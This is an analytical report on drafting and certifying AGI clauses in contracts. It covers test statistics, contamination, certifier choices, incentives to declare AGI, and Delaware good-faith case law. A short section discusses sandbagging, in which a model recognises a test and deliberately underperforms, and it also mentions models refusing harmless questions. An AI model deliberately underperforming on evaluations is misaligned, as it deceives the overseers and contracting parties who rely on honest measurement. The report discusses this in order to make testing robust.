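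Marking adds its own errors, whether an AI model or a person does it. Kelly and colleagues used an AI model to mark the answers, and a second model that reviewed the answers marked wrong classified about 3% of them as ones that might have been acceptable. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites research showing that differences in how strict human examiners were changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results in a British medical examination. Questions with one exact answer avoid most of these errors, but much of the work in an AGI definition, such as advising a client, has no exact answer.

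### Combining the scores

Two composite indices ranked GPT-6 Astra differently. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave it 61 points on a general intelligence index, the same as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 fewer than Claude Fable 5.1. On Epoch AI's index, Astra came first with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 164 and Sol with 162. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that, within the Epoch AI index, Astra was ahead in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. The indices combine different tests, so a clause based on a composite score would need to name the index and its version.

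*The Geometry of Benchmarks* uses gates that require a pass in every family of tests, instead of a composite score. A system's score in each family is its worst result, so one that scored 93%, 91% and 84% on three reasoning batteries would score 84% for reasoning. A system must also stay above the threshold when testers vary the mix of tasks and the test conditions within set limits, so it can't qualify through one lucky selection. However, the paper is purely theoretical. It proposes no threshold values and tests no systems. The level it labels AGI also requires sustained self-improvement, which many contracts would not need.

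Gates can also fail a system that deserves to pass. Suppose there are ten families and each verdict has a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten verdicts are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so a system that is above all ten thresholds would fail about 40% of the time. To be 95% sure of getting all ten right, testers would need each verdict to be right about 99.5% of the time.

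The true chance of ten right verdicts could be higher than 60%, because the errors may not be independent. A bad harness, for example, could lower every score at once. The errors also mostly lead to a missed finding of AGI rather than a false one. A system that falls short in one family can pass only if the verdict on that family is wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time. Gates therefore suit a clause under which a false finding of AGI would do more harm than a missed one.

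Using the worst score in each family makes wrongful failures more likely. A system that can answer 92% of all possible reasoning questions would score at least 90 on a single 100-question battery about 82% of the time, but it would do so on every one of five such batteries only about 38% of the time. Longer batteries would reduce this problem.

### Setting the cut-off

Even a single score is uncertain if the questions are a sample from a larger domain. If a system answers 92 out of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval for its true rate of correct answers across the domain runs from about 85% to 96%, using the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions. If testers repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. True rates of 88% and 94% are both consistent with this result, so testers cannot tell from it whether the system has reached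 a cut-off of 90%.

With 100 questions, the whole interval is above 90% only if the system gets at least 96 right, and below 90% only if it gets at most 84 right. A score from 85 to 95 doesn't establish which side of 90% the system is on. A single error in the answer key could decide whether a system scores 95 or 96. The number of questions needed to settle the result rises steeply as the score approaches the cut-off.

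| Observed score | Questions needed to show that the true rate is above 90% |
|---|---|
| 97% | about 70 |
| 95% | about 140 |
| 93% | about 385 |
| 92% | about 865 |
| 91% | about 3,460 |

This problem arose in *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), which tested 28 AI models on the rules that Australian doctors must follow, such as which medicines the government subsidises. Before the first run, Epstein set a rule for deciding whether the best model had cleared 90%. The model would pass if the whole interval around its score was above 90% and fail if the whole interval was below. Otherwise, the test would need more questions. The best model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, got 127 of 137 questions right, or 92.7%, but the result was undecided because the interval ran from 87.1% to 96.0%.

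After seeing an earlier version of the results, Epstein had already raised the threshold to 95% because one error in ten seemed too many for clinical rules. The result is also inconclusive at 95%. If the score stayed at 92.7%, it would take roughly 475 questions to show that the model was above 90%, and roughly 350 to show that it was below 95%. Epstein disclosed the change and gave a sensible reason, but changing the threshold in a contract after the results were in would itself start a dispute.

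If a test has a pass mark but no undecided zone, every system either passes or fails, but the result for a system near the mark depends mostly on chance. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026), a study of approvals in manufacturing, shows that when a product's true quality equals the threshold, its chance of acceptance tends towards one half. The same mathematics applies to an AI system whose true ability is exactly at the pass mark.

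*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certificates for AI systems, treats the threshold as a value judgement that someone should make publicly and in advance. Testers can then calculate the required number of test cases before they begin. The parties to a contract would need to agree on what happens if the result is undecided. They could require more test cases up to a limit, and if the result were still undecided, the side with the burden of proof would lose.

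The number of tests also needs a limit. A system whose true success rate is exactly 90% has only about a 2% chance of getting at least 96 out of 100 questions right. If one side may demand ten tests with fresh questions and needs the system to pass only one, the chance of a pass rises to about 21%.

The parties could avoid sampling error by defining the threshold as a score on a named list of questions. Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath, for example, corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems in Tier 4. If those problems are treated as a sample of research mathematics, the confidence interval runs from about 87% to 99.6%, so even with only one mistake, the result doesn't settle whether Astra meets a 90% threshold. A contract that only required a score on those 41 problems would remove this uncertainty, but it would be using the list as a proxy for mathematical ability.

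### Contamination

A test is contaminated if the system has seen the questions or answers before, usually in its training data. A high score may then come from memory instead of skill. The usual remedy is to keep the questions private. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize reports top scores only on task sets that are at least partly private. Epstein published 30 questions and kept 112 private. The models did slightly worse on the public questions, which is reassuring, though Epstein says this comparison is not a proper test for contamination.

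Test problems are harder to keep private if a party to the contract helped to pay for the test. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and, before the 2026 revision, had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compared the model's results on the two groups. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the others. If the model had memorised solutions, one would expect it to do better on the first group. The difference was not statistically significant, so the comparison gives no sign of contamination but cannot rule it out.

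For a contract, new questions written after the developer has finished training the model would be safer. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer will usually still see the questions, so testers should not reuse them for a later model.

### Deliberate underperformance

A system might also deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer could train it to fail certain tasks, or the model might recognise a test and hold back. A developer that wanted a low score might only need to reduce the system's reasoning effort. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra's score fell from 62.7% to 17.5% when the testers reduced its reasoning effort from the maximum to low.

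Refusals can have the same effect without any intent to distort the test. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time in *Humanity's First Exam*, although the questions were harmless. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures, which lowered the model's consistency score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

If a system solves one problem and fails an almost identical one, that is weak evidence of sandbagging, because Kelly and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary models. Among the 12 best models, when a group of four similar questions contained any failure, it usually contained only one. It would help more if testers could choose the settings themselves and compare the test results with records of how customers use the same system.

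### The gap between test and workplace

Burnell and colleagues warn that cognitive tests cannot replace tests of complete tasks in the setting where people will use a system. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, two tests of longer practical tasks. These scores show that a party could not infer one kind of result from the other, but they aren't on a common scale, so they do not prove that Astra was worse at practical work than at mathematics.

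A test can also understate how well a system would perform at work. In AusClinBench, models answered first from memory and then with the relevant rule supplied. In 684 of the 791 cases where a model failed at least one version, it was wrong from memory but right with the rule. A doctor's software could look up the rule, although it might not always find the right one. If an AGI clause concerns work, its test should give the system the reference material that a human worker would have.

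### What testing can deliver

These problems weaken low scores as evidence more than high ones. A system can easily fail a test for reasons such as a poor harness, too little effort, refusals or deliberate underperformance. Success is hard to fake when the questions are new to the system, both sides have agreed on the conditions and an independent marker scores the answers. A good test can therefore show more convincingly that a system has reached a defined level than that it has not. This suits a clause that requires the side claiming AGI has arrived to prove it, provided that side has enough access to the system to test it properly.

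Testing also gives a clear result when a system scores far from the cut-off. If the cut-off is 90 and a system gets 70 of 100 questions right, nobody needs a larger sample. Disputes over sampling error will mostly arise while a system is close to the cut-off, and that period may be short, because scores can rise as fast as they did on FrontierMath. The parties could then wait for the next model instead of arguing over the current one, although months of delay might be worth a great deal of money to one of them.

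A careful test costs little compared with what can depend on such a clause. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session. At that rate, testing 3,850 people for one session each would cost about $443,000. Skilled professionals would charge more and many tasks would take longer, but even at ten times the price, the human baseline would cost less than $5 million, a tiny fraction of the value of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI.

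## Deciding who certifies that the level has been reached

Test scores alone do not end a licence. A person or body, the certifier, has to find that the system has reached the level, and the contract or the law has to give that finding legal effect. Under Microsoft and OpenAI's early terms, the certifier was OpenAI's board. From October 2025, an independent panel had to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

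Aguilera Briones proposes auditing any definition of AGI by asking who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, who can verify this from outside, and who may revise it. The early terms do badly on this audit because OpenAI supplied both the definition and the certifier. Aguilera Briones accepts that a definition can be sound even if its author profits from it, but considers such a definition less fit to serve as a public standard.

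### Six possible certifiers

| Certifier | What it can know | Who chooses it | Standard it applies | How far a court will review its finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's board | Almost everything, including unreleased models | The developer | The contract's definition, as the board reads it | Depends on the contract; US courts usually require good faith at least |
| Board with the counterparty's consent | The same, but the counterparty knows only what the developer shares | Each side makes its own decision | The contract's definition, as both sides read it | A court can decide whether a refusal was unreasonable, if the contract forbids that |
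| Independent panel | Whatever the contract lets it see and test | Both parties, or a neutral body they name | The question in its instructions | Very little |
| Arbitrator | Evidence that the parties present or that the arbitrator orders | Both parties, or a neutral body they name | The contract and its governing law | Little, and mostly about procedure |
| Court | Evidence from both sides, including documents it orders them to disclose | The state | The contract and its governing law | A higher court can correct errors of law |
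| Public agency | Whatever the law lets it demand | The government | A statute or regulation | Whether the agency stayed within its powers and acted reasonably |

A board has the best access to the system but may lack the expertise or independence to judge it. The *Complaint* (2024) that began Elon Musk's state-court suit against OpenAI alleged that the directors who joined after November 2023 lacked substantial AI expertise and could not decide independently whether OpenAI had reached AGI. No court ruled on the allegation. A board can hire experts, so lack of independence is the more serious problem.

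Requiring the counterparty's consent stops the developer from deciding alone, but it also lets the counterparty block a correct finding. If the counterparty refuses, the two sides may end up in court over whether the refusal was reasonable.

A public agency would have more authority than a private panel, but two companies cannot assign it duties by contract. The nursing-home buyers in the Cobble Hill case could rely on New York's health department because it already had power over the price. No agency has a comparable role in certifying AGI, so for now the parties would have to choose among the other five options.

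### How expert determination differs from arbitration

In expert determination, the parties agree to accept a specialist's answer to a question. *Expert Determination* (2023) lists rent reviews, share valuations and certificates under construction contracts as the traditional uses. In these cases the expert receives a narrow, clear question, but some newer contracts send entire disputes to an expert.

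An AGI clause could ask an expert to decide either a narrow question or something closer to an entire dispute. Deciding whether a system scored at least 90% on specified tasks under specified conditions is much like valuing shares. Deciding whether the system is AGI is broader, because the expert has to interpret the contract before examining the system.

An arbitrator acts as a private judge and decides on the evidence and arguments that both sides present. An expert can usually investigate independently and rely on professional knowledge, which would help a panel that wanted to run its own tests. Contracts often state which role applies. In *Dispute resolution*, an example on the UK government's legislation website, the expert acts "as an expert and not as an arbitrator", and the written decision is final unless there is manifest error or fraud.

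The choice between arbitration and expert determination affects how a losing party can challenge the decision. English courts can set aside an arbitral award for serious irregularity and hear limited appeals on points of law, but these safeguards do not apply to expert determination. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, successful challenges to an expert's determination are fairly unusual, and a party can bring one only for fraud or failure to follow instructions unless the contract makes an exception for manifest error.

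In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act also limits challenges to arbitral awards. Simpson Thacher, another law firm, lists corruption or fraud, evident partiality, and misconduct such as refusing to hear material evidence as grounds for setting an award aside. A court can also do so if the arbitrators exceeded their powers. An ordinary mistake about what "AGI" means would not normally be enough to overturn an award.

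A court can enforce an arbitral award directly, and an international treaty helps the winner enforce it abroad. Someone who wins an expert determination may instead have to sue for breach of contract if the other side ignores it.

A 2025 English case about London's Olympic stadium shows how a challenge for manifest error works. An expert had decided that WH Holding, the parent company of West Ham United football club, owed the stadium company E20 £3.6 million. The contract made the expert's determination binding unless it contained a manifest error. As Macfarlanes explains, the High Court could decide only whether WH Holding had proved the errors it alleged, and was not hearing an appeal from the expert's decision. Hill Dickinson's *Court finds expert determination not binding due to manifest errors* reports that the judge defined manifest errors as errors that are obvious, could obviously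 affect the result, and leave no room for a difference of opinion. Applying that test, the judge held that the determination was not binding. The case later went to appeal.

A precise definition would make an AGI panel's finding easier to predict and, under this test, easier for a court to review. Suppose the contract referred to "most" cognitive tasks and the panel took that to mean 60% of them. A court could hardly call this an obvious error. If the contract had specified 80%, using 60% would be both an obvious error and a departure from the panel's instructions, and the losing party could challenge the result on either ground.

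### What the 2025 terms leave open

OpenAI announced an "independent expert panel", which suggests expert determination but does not establish it. The panel's members, its evidence, any right of appeal and several other points remain open.

| Point left open | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Whether the panel acts as an expert or an arbitrator | This determines how a party can challenge or enforce the finding |
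| Who chooses the last member if the parties cannot agree | That person may decide the outcome |
| What "verify" means | The panel might check whether OpenAI's declaration was reasonable, or decide the question afresh |
| Whether the panel can interpret the definition | If it cannot, a dispute about meaning must go elsewhere first |
| Whether the panel can run its own tests | If it sees only the results OpenAI selects, it may miss unfavourable ones |
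| What vote it needs and whether it must give reasons | A split panel might reach no decision, and errors are harder to prove without reasons |
| Whether OpenAI can try again after a rejection | Repeated declarations would give a borderline system more chances to pass |

The full agreement may answer some of these questions. But if a drafter copied only the announced wording, the parties would have to argue about the panel's powers before the panel could examine a system.

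### Could a court decide?

Musk asked two courts to rule that OpenAI had reached AGI. In his state-court suit, filed in February 2024, he asked for a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He sought the same ruling for Q*, a model his lawyers believed OpenAI was developing.

As evidence that GPT-4 was AGI, Musk's lawyers cited its scores at the 90th percentile on a bar exam and the 99th percentile on a test of verbal reasoning, along with Microsoft researchers' description of it as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of an AGI system. This evidence was weak, because exams cover a small part of human work and "incomplete" supports the opposite conclusion at least as well. The lawyers also described AGI as a machine with intelligence "for a wide variety of tasks like a human", which is a much easier standard to meet than outperforming people at most economically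 valuable work.

The request also had legal problems. Musk was not a party to Microsoft's licence and had not made Microsoft a defendant, so a judge would have had to rule on Microsoft's rights without hearing from it. His lawyers also acknowledged that the licence left the decision about AGI to OpenAI's board, so they would have needed to persuade the judge to replace the board's decision with the court's.

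In *Defendants' Application for Complex Designation* (2024), filed a week later, OpenAI's lawyers denied that the technology was AGI. They called the requested relief extraordinary and expected disputes over expert evidence and access to OpenAI's confidential technology.

After dropping the state case, Musk repeated the request in a federal *Complaint* (2024) that August, this time as a fallback and again without suing Microsoft. His lawyers first asked the court to declare Microsoft's licence void. If the licence was valid, they wanted a ruling that GPT-4, two of its successors and other OpenAI models were AGI.

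Musk expanded the federal case from 15 claims to 26 in November 2024, according to Claims Journal's *Musk Escalates Altman Legal Feud, Casting OpenAI as Monopolist* (2024). But the remedies in his *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), filed the following May, no longer included a ruling on AGI. He had dropped that request at some point in the previous nine months. Three weeks before the May filing, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) had dismissed part of the case in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, but it is unclear whether this was connected to the dropped request.

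Only two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, went to trial in 2026, after Musk asked to streamline the case (Fortune, 2026). AGI still came up constantly because it is part of OpenAI's mission. But Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that "this isn't a technical case", according to The Information, and barred both sides from discussing AGI's risks in detail.

After deliberating for about two hours, the jury found that both claims had been filed too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the verdict was advisory and that the jurors did not need to decide whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge agreed with the jury's finding. Neither of Musk's suits therefore produced a ruling on AGI.

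Despite this history, a court could decide whether the level has been reached if one of the contracting parties sued. Judges resolve technical patent disputes with the help of expert witnesses, and they could do the same for an AGI clause. They could also settle what the definition means, and a party could appeal if the judge made a legal error.

Delay would be a bigger problem. More than two years passed between Musk's first complaint and the verdict, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in the meantime. A judgment about GPT-4 could still have settled who owed what for the earlier period, but it would have come too late to guide the companies' decisions about that model.

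### How committees declare credit events

Financial markets already use private panels to decide when a trigger has occurred. A credit default swap works somewhat like insurance on a borrower's debts. The seller pays the buyer if the borrower suffers a "credit event", such as bankruptcy or failure to pay. Many separate contracts can depend on the same borrower, so a Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee makes one decision for the whole market. Scott O'Malia (2025), chief executive of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), explains that clearing these swaps would be impossible without such a decision. (Clearing puts a central institution between buyers and sellers.)

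The committee members know the contracts, but their decisions can affect their own investments. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Determinations Committee Decision* records a 2020 vote by members including Goldman Sachs, JP Morgan, Citadel and Elliott, all active in financial markets.

The committees use voting rules to limit this conflict. ISDA (2012) describes an 80% threshold, or 12 of 15 votes, for questions that require interpreting the contract definitions. If the vote does not reach the threshold, the question goes to outside reviewers. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Amendment to Section 4 (External Review)* (2020) lists the questions eligible for that review, including whether a credit event has occurred.

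This procedure came into use when a committee could not decide whether a government intervention at the Portuguese bank Novo Banco counted as a credit event. GlobalCapital's *ISDA overhaul is grounds for dancing in the street* observed that contract definitions can hardly cover every change in legislation or government intervention. Even an experienced committee with detailed definitions therefore needs a way to resolve disagreements about what the definitions mean.

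Under changes that ISDA (2016) announced, every firm on the committees must also have written policies or procedures on who makes its decisions, how it manages conflicts of interest and what records it keeps. Concerns about independence remained. ISDA (2024) commissioned an outside review of the committees' governance and membership, and Mayer Brown's *Comprehensive Review Of The Functioning Of Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024) reports that market participants supported most of the proposed reforms. In July 2025 the committees voted to create a separate governance committee.

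An AGI panel could borrow the voting rule. Microsoft and OpenAI could each appoint two members, and those four could choose a neutral chair. With a simple majority, the chair would decide whenever the two sides split. If a finding needed four of the five votes, at least one appointee from each company would have to support it. Under that rule, the parties would need an outside reviewer or a default result for deadlocks.

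The rest of the model is harder to apply to AGI. Credit committees use the same definitions for many borrowers, so their members and the market can learn from earlier decisions, but an AGI panel might meet only once.

### Why prediction markets use announcements

Prediction markets on AGI avoid much of this difficulty by asking whether a company has announced it. In early June 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027 at 12%, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*. The market handled disputes through a system called UMA, in which someone proposes an outcome that stands unless another person disputes it. If someone does, holders of UMA's digital token can vote on the answer.

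The rules in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* take a similar approach. The market pays out if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI by a given date, and the rules name OpenAI as the source that verifies the outcome. Nobody has to test the model, but OpenAI controls the event that other people are betting on.

Even an announcement can be ambiguous. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" in September 2026, traders could have disagreed about whether he was announcing AGI for the company or only giving a personal opinion. It is unclear how either market treated his remarks. Jensen Huang's similar statement should not have counted, because the rules require an announcement from OpenAI.

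A market could reduce this uncertainty by requiring a formal company statement with specified wording. The same requirement would help in a contract that requires a declaration before a panel can act. It would make clear whether OpenAI had made the declaration, but the panel would still have to decide whether the declaration was correct.

### What a panel can do with a vague definition

A panel can check facts even when the definition is vague. It can confirm which model the developer tested, rerun the tests, check whether test questions appeared in the model's training data, and decide whether the scores are reliable. If the contract provides a scoring guide, the panel can also judge work that has no single correct answer, such as legal advice. Specialist knowledge is most useful for questions like these.

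The panel cannot use that knowledge to determine what the parties meant. In the earlier ten-task example, the system reached the median on seven tasks, but those tasks accounted for only 42% of total wages. Five experts could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the system did "most" of the work. Two might count tasks and three might count wages, so the vote would depend on which experts the parties had appointed.

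Courts accept appraisers' valuations even though appraisers also disagree about methods, but appraisers have an established body of practice that limits the methods they can reasonably use. AI researchers have no comparable practice for applying a definition of AGI.

The parties can still authorize the panel to choose a meaning, and its finding may then bind them. This could be better than no decision, especially if both sides value a quick and final answer. But the panel would be filling in part of their agreement as well as measuring the system. If the parties want it only to measure, they need to settle the meaning themselves, or have an arbitrator or court settle it, before testing begins.

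## Allowing for what each party gains from the answer

Even if a panel is independent, the companies that write the definition, decide when to declare AGI and supply much of the evidence have a stake in the answer. A drafter can estimate roughly how much each company stands to gain or lose before anyone signs.

### Who wants an early finding?

| Party | If AGI is found early | If AGI is found late or never |
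|---|---|---|
| Developer whose licence ends at AGI | Can sell new systems elsewhere and stop sharing revenue | Stays bound by the licence |
| Licensee | Loses access or income | Keeps both |
| Investor in the developer | Owns part of a freer company, possibly with new legal duties | Owns part of a company that still shares its revenue |
| Rival of the licensee | Can start selling the developer's systems | Stays shut out |
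| Rival of the developer | May face a more heavily regulated competitor | Competes on the same terms as before |
| Developer whose legal duties start at AGI | Has to meet those duties | Avoids them |

Some parties appear in more than one row. After October 2025, Microsoft was OpenAI's licensee and owned roughly 27% of it. If a finding of AGI had moved $10 billion from Microsoft to OpenAI, Microsoft would have recovered about $2.7 billion through its shares and still been about $7.3 billion worse off. Its stake therefore gave it only a weak reason to accept the finding.

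A developer may also want its system to count as AGI under a contract but not under a statute. In 2025 OpenAI stood to gain from a finding of AGI under its agreement with Microsoft, but a statute that imposed safety duties on AGI would have given it a reason to deny that it had built AGI. The company could take both positions without contradicting itself if the contract set the threshold at DeepMind's Competent level and the statute set it at Exceptional. If both used the same wording, however, a regulator could use the company's declaration to Microsoft as evidence that the statute applied.

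### When does it pay to declare AGI, or to dispute it?

Suppose a developer gains $10 billion if its declaration of AGI survives a challenge and loses $1 billion, in legal costs and damage to its business relationships, if it fails. If p is the chance that the declaration survives, the developer makes money on average by declaring when 10p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. The developer should therefore declare even if its own lawyers expect a 90% chance of losing.

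The licensee would lose $10 billion if the declaration stood. Contesting it would cost $0.5 billion, win or lose, so the licensee gains on average by contesting if its chance of winning is above 5%.

If both sides agree on the odds, the developer declares once p exceeds 9%, and the licensee disputes the declaration unless p exceeds 95%. If the system improves gradually, p will pass 9% long before it reaches 95%, so most declarations will be disputed unless developers wait for overwhelming evidence.

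A vaguer definition leaves these percentages unchanged but puts more systems between them. Suppose a system is scored out of 100, and both sides expect the certifier to set the threshold at about 70, with normally distributed uncertainty. If a precise definition keeps the standard deviation to 2 points, a declaration is both worth making and worth contesting when the score is between about 67 and 73. If a vague definition raises the standard deviation to 10 points, that range widens to about 57 to 86. A system that gains one point a month would spend about six months in the first range and about two and a half years in the second.

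Many of these disputes would end in a settlement. If p is 30%, the developer can expect to gain $2.3 billion from a contested declaration, while the licensee can expect to lose $3.5 billion, including its costs. Both would do better if the licensee paid the developer about $3 billion to settle. A weak claim to have reached AGI can therefore be worth billions to the developer even if no panel examines the system.

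Something like this may have happened in 2025. The Information described a "high-stakes negotiation" over AGI between the two companies. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, adds that Microsoft was reportedly pushing to remove the clause and had considered walking away from the deal. OpenAI obtained new terms that October without declaring AGI. But it also needed Microsoft's approval for its restructuring, so nobody outside the talks can tell how much the clause contributed to the new terms.

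The example leaves out the value of a continuing relationship. OpenAI relied on Microsoft's computing power, so it might have lost far more from a failed declaration than a tenth of what it would have gained from a successful one. If the loss equalled the gain, OpenAI could expect to benefit from declaring only if the chance of success were above 50%.

### Influencing the answer

A developer that writes the scale can decide what to leave out. In an article on OpenAI's five stages, Goldman suggested that omitting AGI left the company free either to climb the stages steadily or to announce a sudden breakthrough. Telling staff that it was close to level 2 also made OpenAI look neither behind its rivals nor alarmingly far ahead.

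This is a journalist's interpretation, and Altman gave a different reason. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* quotes his January 2025 remark about the five levels that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI". He hoped the levels would describe progress better than a yes-or-no question. Google DeepMind's researchers also preferred stages, and no known contract of theirs depended on AGI, so preferring stages is not by itself a sign of self-interest.

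A scale's author can also benefit from delaying its publication. OpenAI's unpublished "Five Levels" paper is the best-documented example, although the company denied that the Microsoft contract was a reason for holding it back.

A developer can also choose which test results to publish. OpenAI's launch materials for GPT-6 Astra omitted GDPval, a test of economic work that covers tasks in 44 occupations. Tech Trenches considers GDPval closer to the charter's definition than any other test the company runs, but accepts that omitting it does not disprove AGI. A high score would not have proved AGI either, because GDPval consists of one-off tasks. OpenAI did publish Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench, which suggests it does not publish only near-perfect scores, but that result was also a large improvement on the previous model's 13.3%.

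There is no known example in the public record of the Microsoft partnership of OpenAI making a model underperform on a test to avoid a finding of AGI. This is weak reassurance, because an outsider would struggle to detect deliberate underperformance, and until 2026 OpenAI had more reason under its contract to seek a finding of AGI than to avoid one.

### Did OpenAI drop the term for strategic reasons?

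Altman repeatedly played down the term AGI in 2025. In January he called it "a very sloppy term". At the data company Snowflake's conference that summer, he said the question of how to define AGI mostly "doesn't matter", according to AI Magazine (2025). In August he told CNBC, "I think it's not a super useful term", in an interview that Newsio (2025) reproduces.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman that this was a way to avoid regulation. He compared Altman to a cocaine salesman who says it is unclear whether cocaine is a drug. Tegmark may be right, but Goldman's article also contains a simpler explanation, which is that GPT-5 had just disappointed many people and talk of AGI was raising expectations that the technology could not meet.

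The contract gave OpenAI the opposite incentive. Until October 2025, a finding of AGI could have ended Microsoft's access to new technology, so OpenAI would probably have promoted the term if it were trying to get the most out of the clause. Altman may have wanted to reassure Microsoft during the negotiations, or he may have meant what he said. One can find a motive for talking AGI up or down, so neither kind of statement is good evidence of strategy.

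Brockman made his "AGI era" statement 129 days after an amendment removed the AGI condition from OpenAI's payments. OpenAI could no longer escape those payments by reaching AGI, so that could not have been a motive for the statement. Calling Astra AGI also seems to have added little regulatory burden. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the US government's review before release was voluntary, and that the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

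The timing does not establish that the contract had kept OpenAI quiet before. Astra was a new and much stronger model, so the company had a better reason to talk about AGI in September than in April. Its executives had also talked about AGI in similar terms while the trigger was in force. In January 2025 Altman wrote that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI", and his podcast remark that "we built AGI" came late that year.

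OpenAI had other reasons to want attention in September. Tech Trenches points out that the company was valued at $852 billion in March and confirmed in June that it had filed confidentially to go public. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, thinks Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term. Altman had apparently called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" only days earlier, according to Hermes (2026), in *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*, an AI-written blog post that cites the Guardian. If so, the company's two most prominent leaders had not agreed on what to say about AGI.

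Brockman's reply to reporters that AGI no longer had a contractual trigger is better evidence than the dates. He evidently knew that the word had once had legal consequences and felt able to use it more loosely once they were gone. His reply does not show whether he would have stayed silent under the old terms. Aguilera Briones similarly concludes that, for the 2026 amendment, "any reading of motive is inference, not record".

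### What does good faith require?

The closest legal parallels are earnouts, which are extra payments that the buyer of a company agrees to make later if the business reaches certain milestones. As with an AGI trigger, a large sum depends on a future event that one party can influence.

In 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion plus up to $2.35 billion for meeting ten milestones. J&J paid none of the $2.35 billion. Holmes, Halper and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court’s Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract*, explain that the dispute depended on the wording of the milestones. The first milestone for one robot required 510(k) clearance, but the US Food and Drug Administration decided that the robot had to go through a different process, De Novo review. The trial judge used the duty of good faith to treat De Novo approval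 as equivalent to 510(k) clearance.

Delaware's Supreme Court reversed that part of the decision in January 2026. Every Delaware contract contains an implied duty of good faith, but LeGrow (2026), in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, confines it to two situations. A court can use it to fill a gap left by an event the parties could not have anticipated, or to require a party with discretion over a central part of the contract to use that discretion reasonably. The change in the approval process was foreseeable, so the sellers should have bargained for protection against it.

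The first limit matters for any AGI clause that names a benchmark, because benchmarks often change or become too easy. A court would probably regard this as foreseeable and decline to substitute a newer version. *Earnout Lessons from Del. Supreme Court Decision in J&J v. Fortis Advisors* (2026), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, cites advice from the law firm Fried Frank that also suits benchmarks: drafters should consider what happens if a regulator eliminates, replaces or modifies the specified approval.

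If Delaware law governed the early terms, the rule on discretion would have applied to OpenAI's board. A board that declared AGI without believing it, only to escape the licence, would probably have breached the duty. But Microsoft would have had a much weaker case if the directors sincerely read "most economically valuable work" permissively.

Acting in one's own financial interest is not bad faith by itself. In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), another Delaware case, a video game publisher complained that two founders of a studio it had bought had stayed on in reduced roles to protect their earnout. The court found no bad faith, because the founders had been open about their roles and the contract did not require them to keep their old ones. A developer that openly times an honest declaration to suit its finances could make a similar argument.

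Courts are stricter about deception. J&J's chief executive described one $100 million milestone as almost certain without mentioning a patient's death in a related study and the investigation that followed. The Supreme Court upheld the finding of fraud. A developer would run a similar risk if it told a licensee that AGI was far off while hiding test results that suggested otherwise, and the licensee relied on that statement when it agreed to new terms.

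The duty of good faith varies between jurisdictions. McCarthy Tétrault's *Good Faith in M&A Deals at the Supreme Court of Delaware* reports that Canadian courts are developing duties to perform contracts honestly and to exercise contractual discretion reasonably.

### Preventing the condition from occurring

Under American contract law, as summarised in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a party generally cannot benefit from the failure of a condition if its own breach helped to cause that failure. A developer with no duty to test its system or seek a finding of AGI commits no breach by doing neither, so a licensee or investor may have no remedy.

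J&J had accepted such a duty. The contract required it to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach the milestones, and defined those efforts by J&J's usual practice for its own priority devices. Instead, J&J made the Auris robot compete with its own robot, merged the two projects and removed some of the staff bonuses for reaching the milestones. The Supreme Court upheld the finding that this breached the contract and caused J&J to miss later milestones. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the sellers, puts the final judgment at about $811 million.

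An AGI clause could require the developer to test a system with at least the effort, tools and settings it uses for its own product launches. A certifier could then compare the contractual test results with the launch results instead of judging what counts as reasonable effort.

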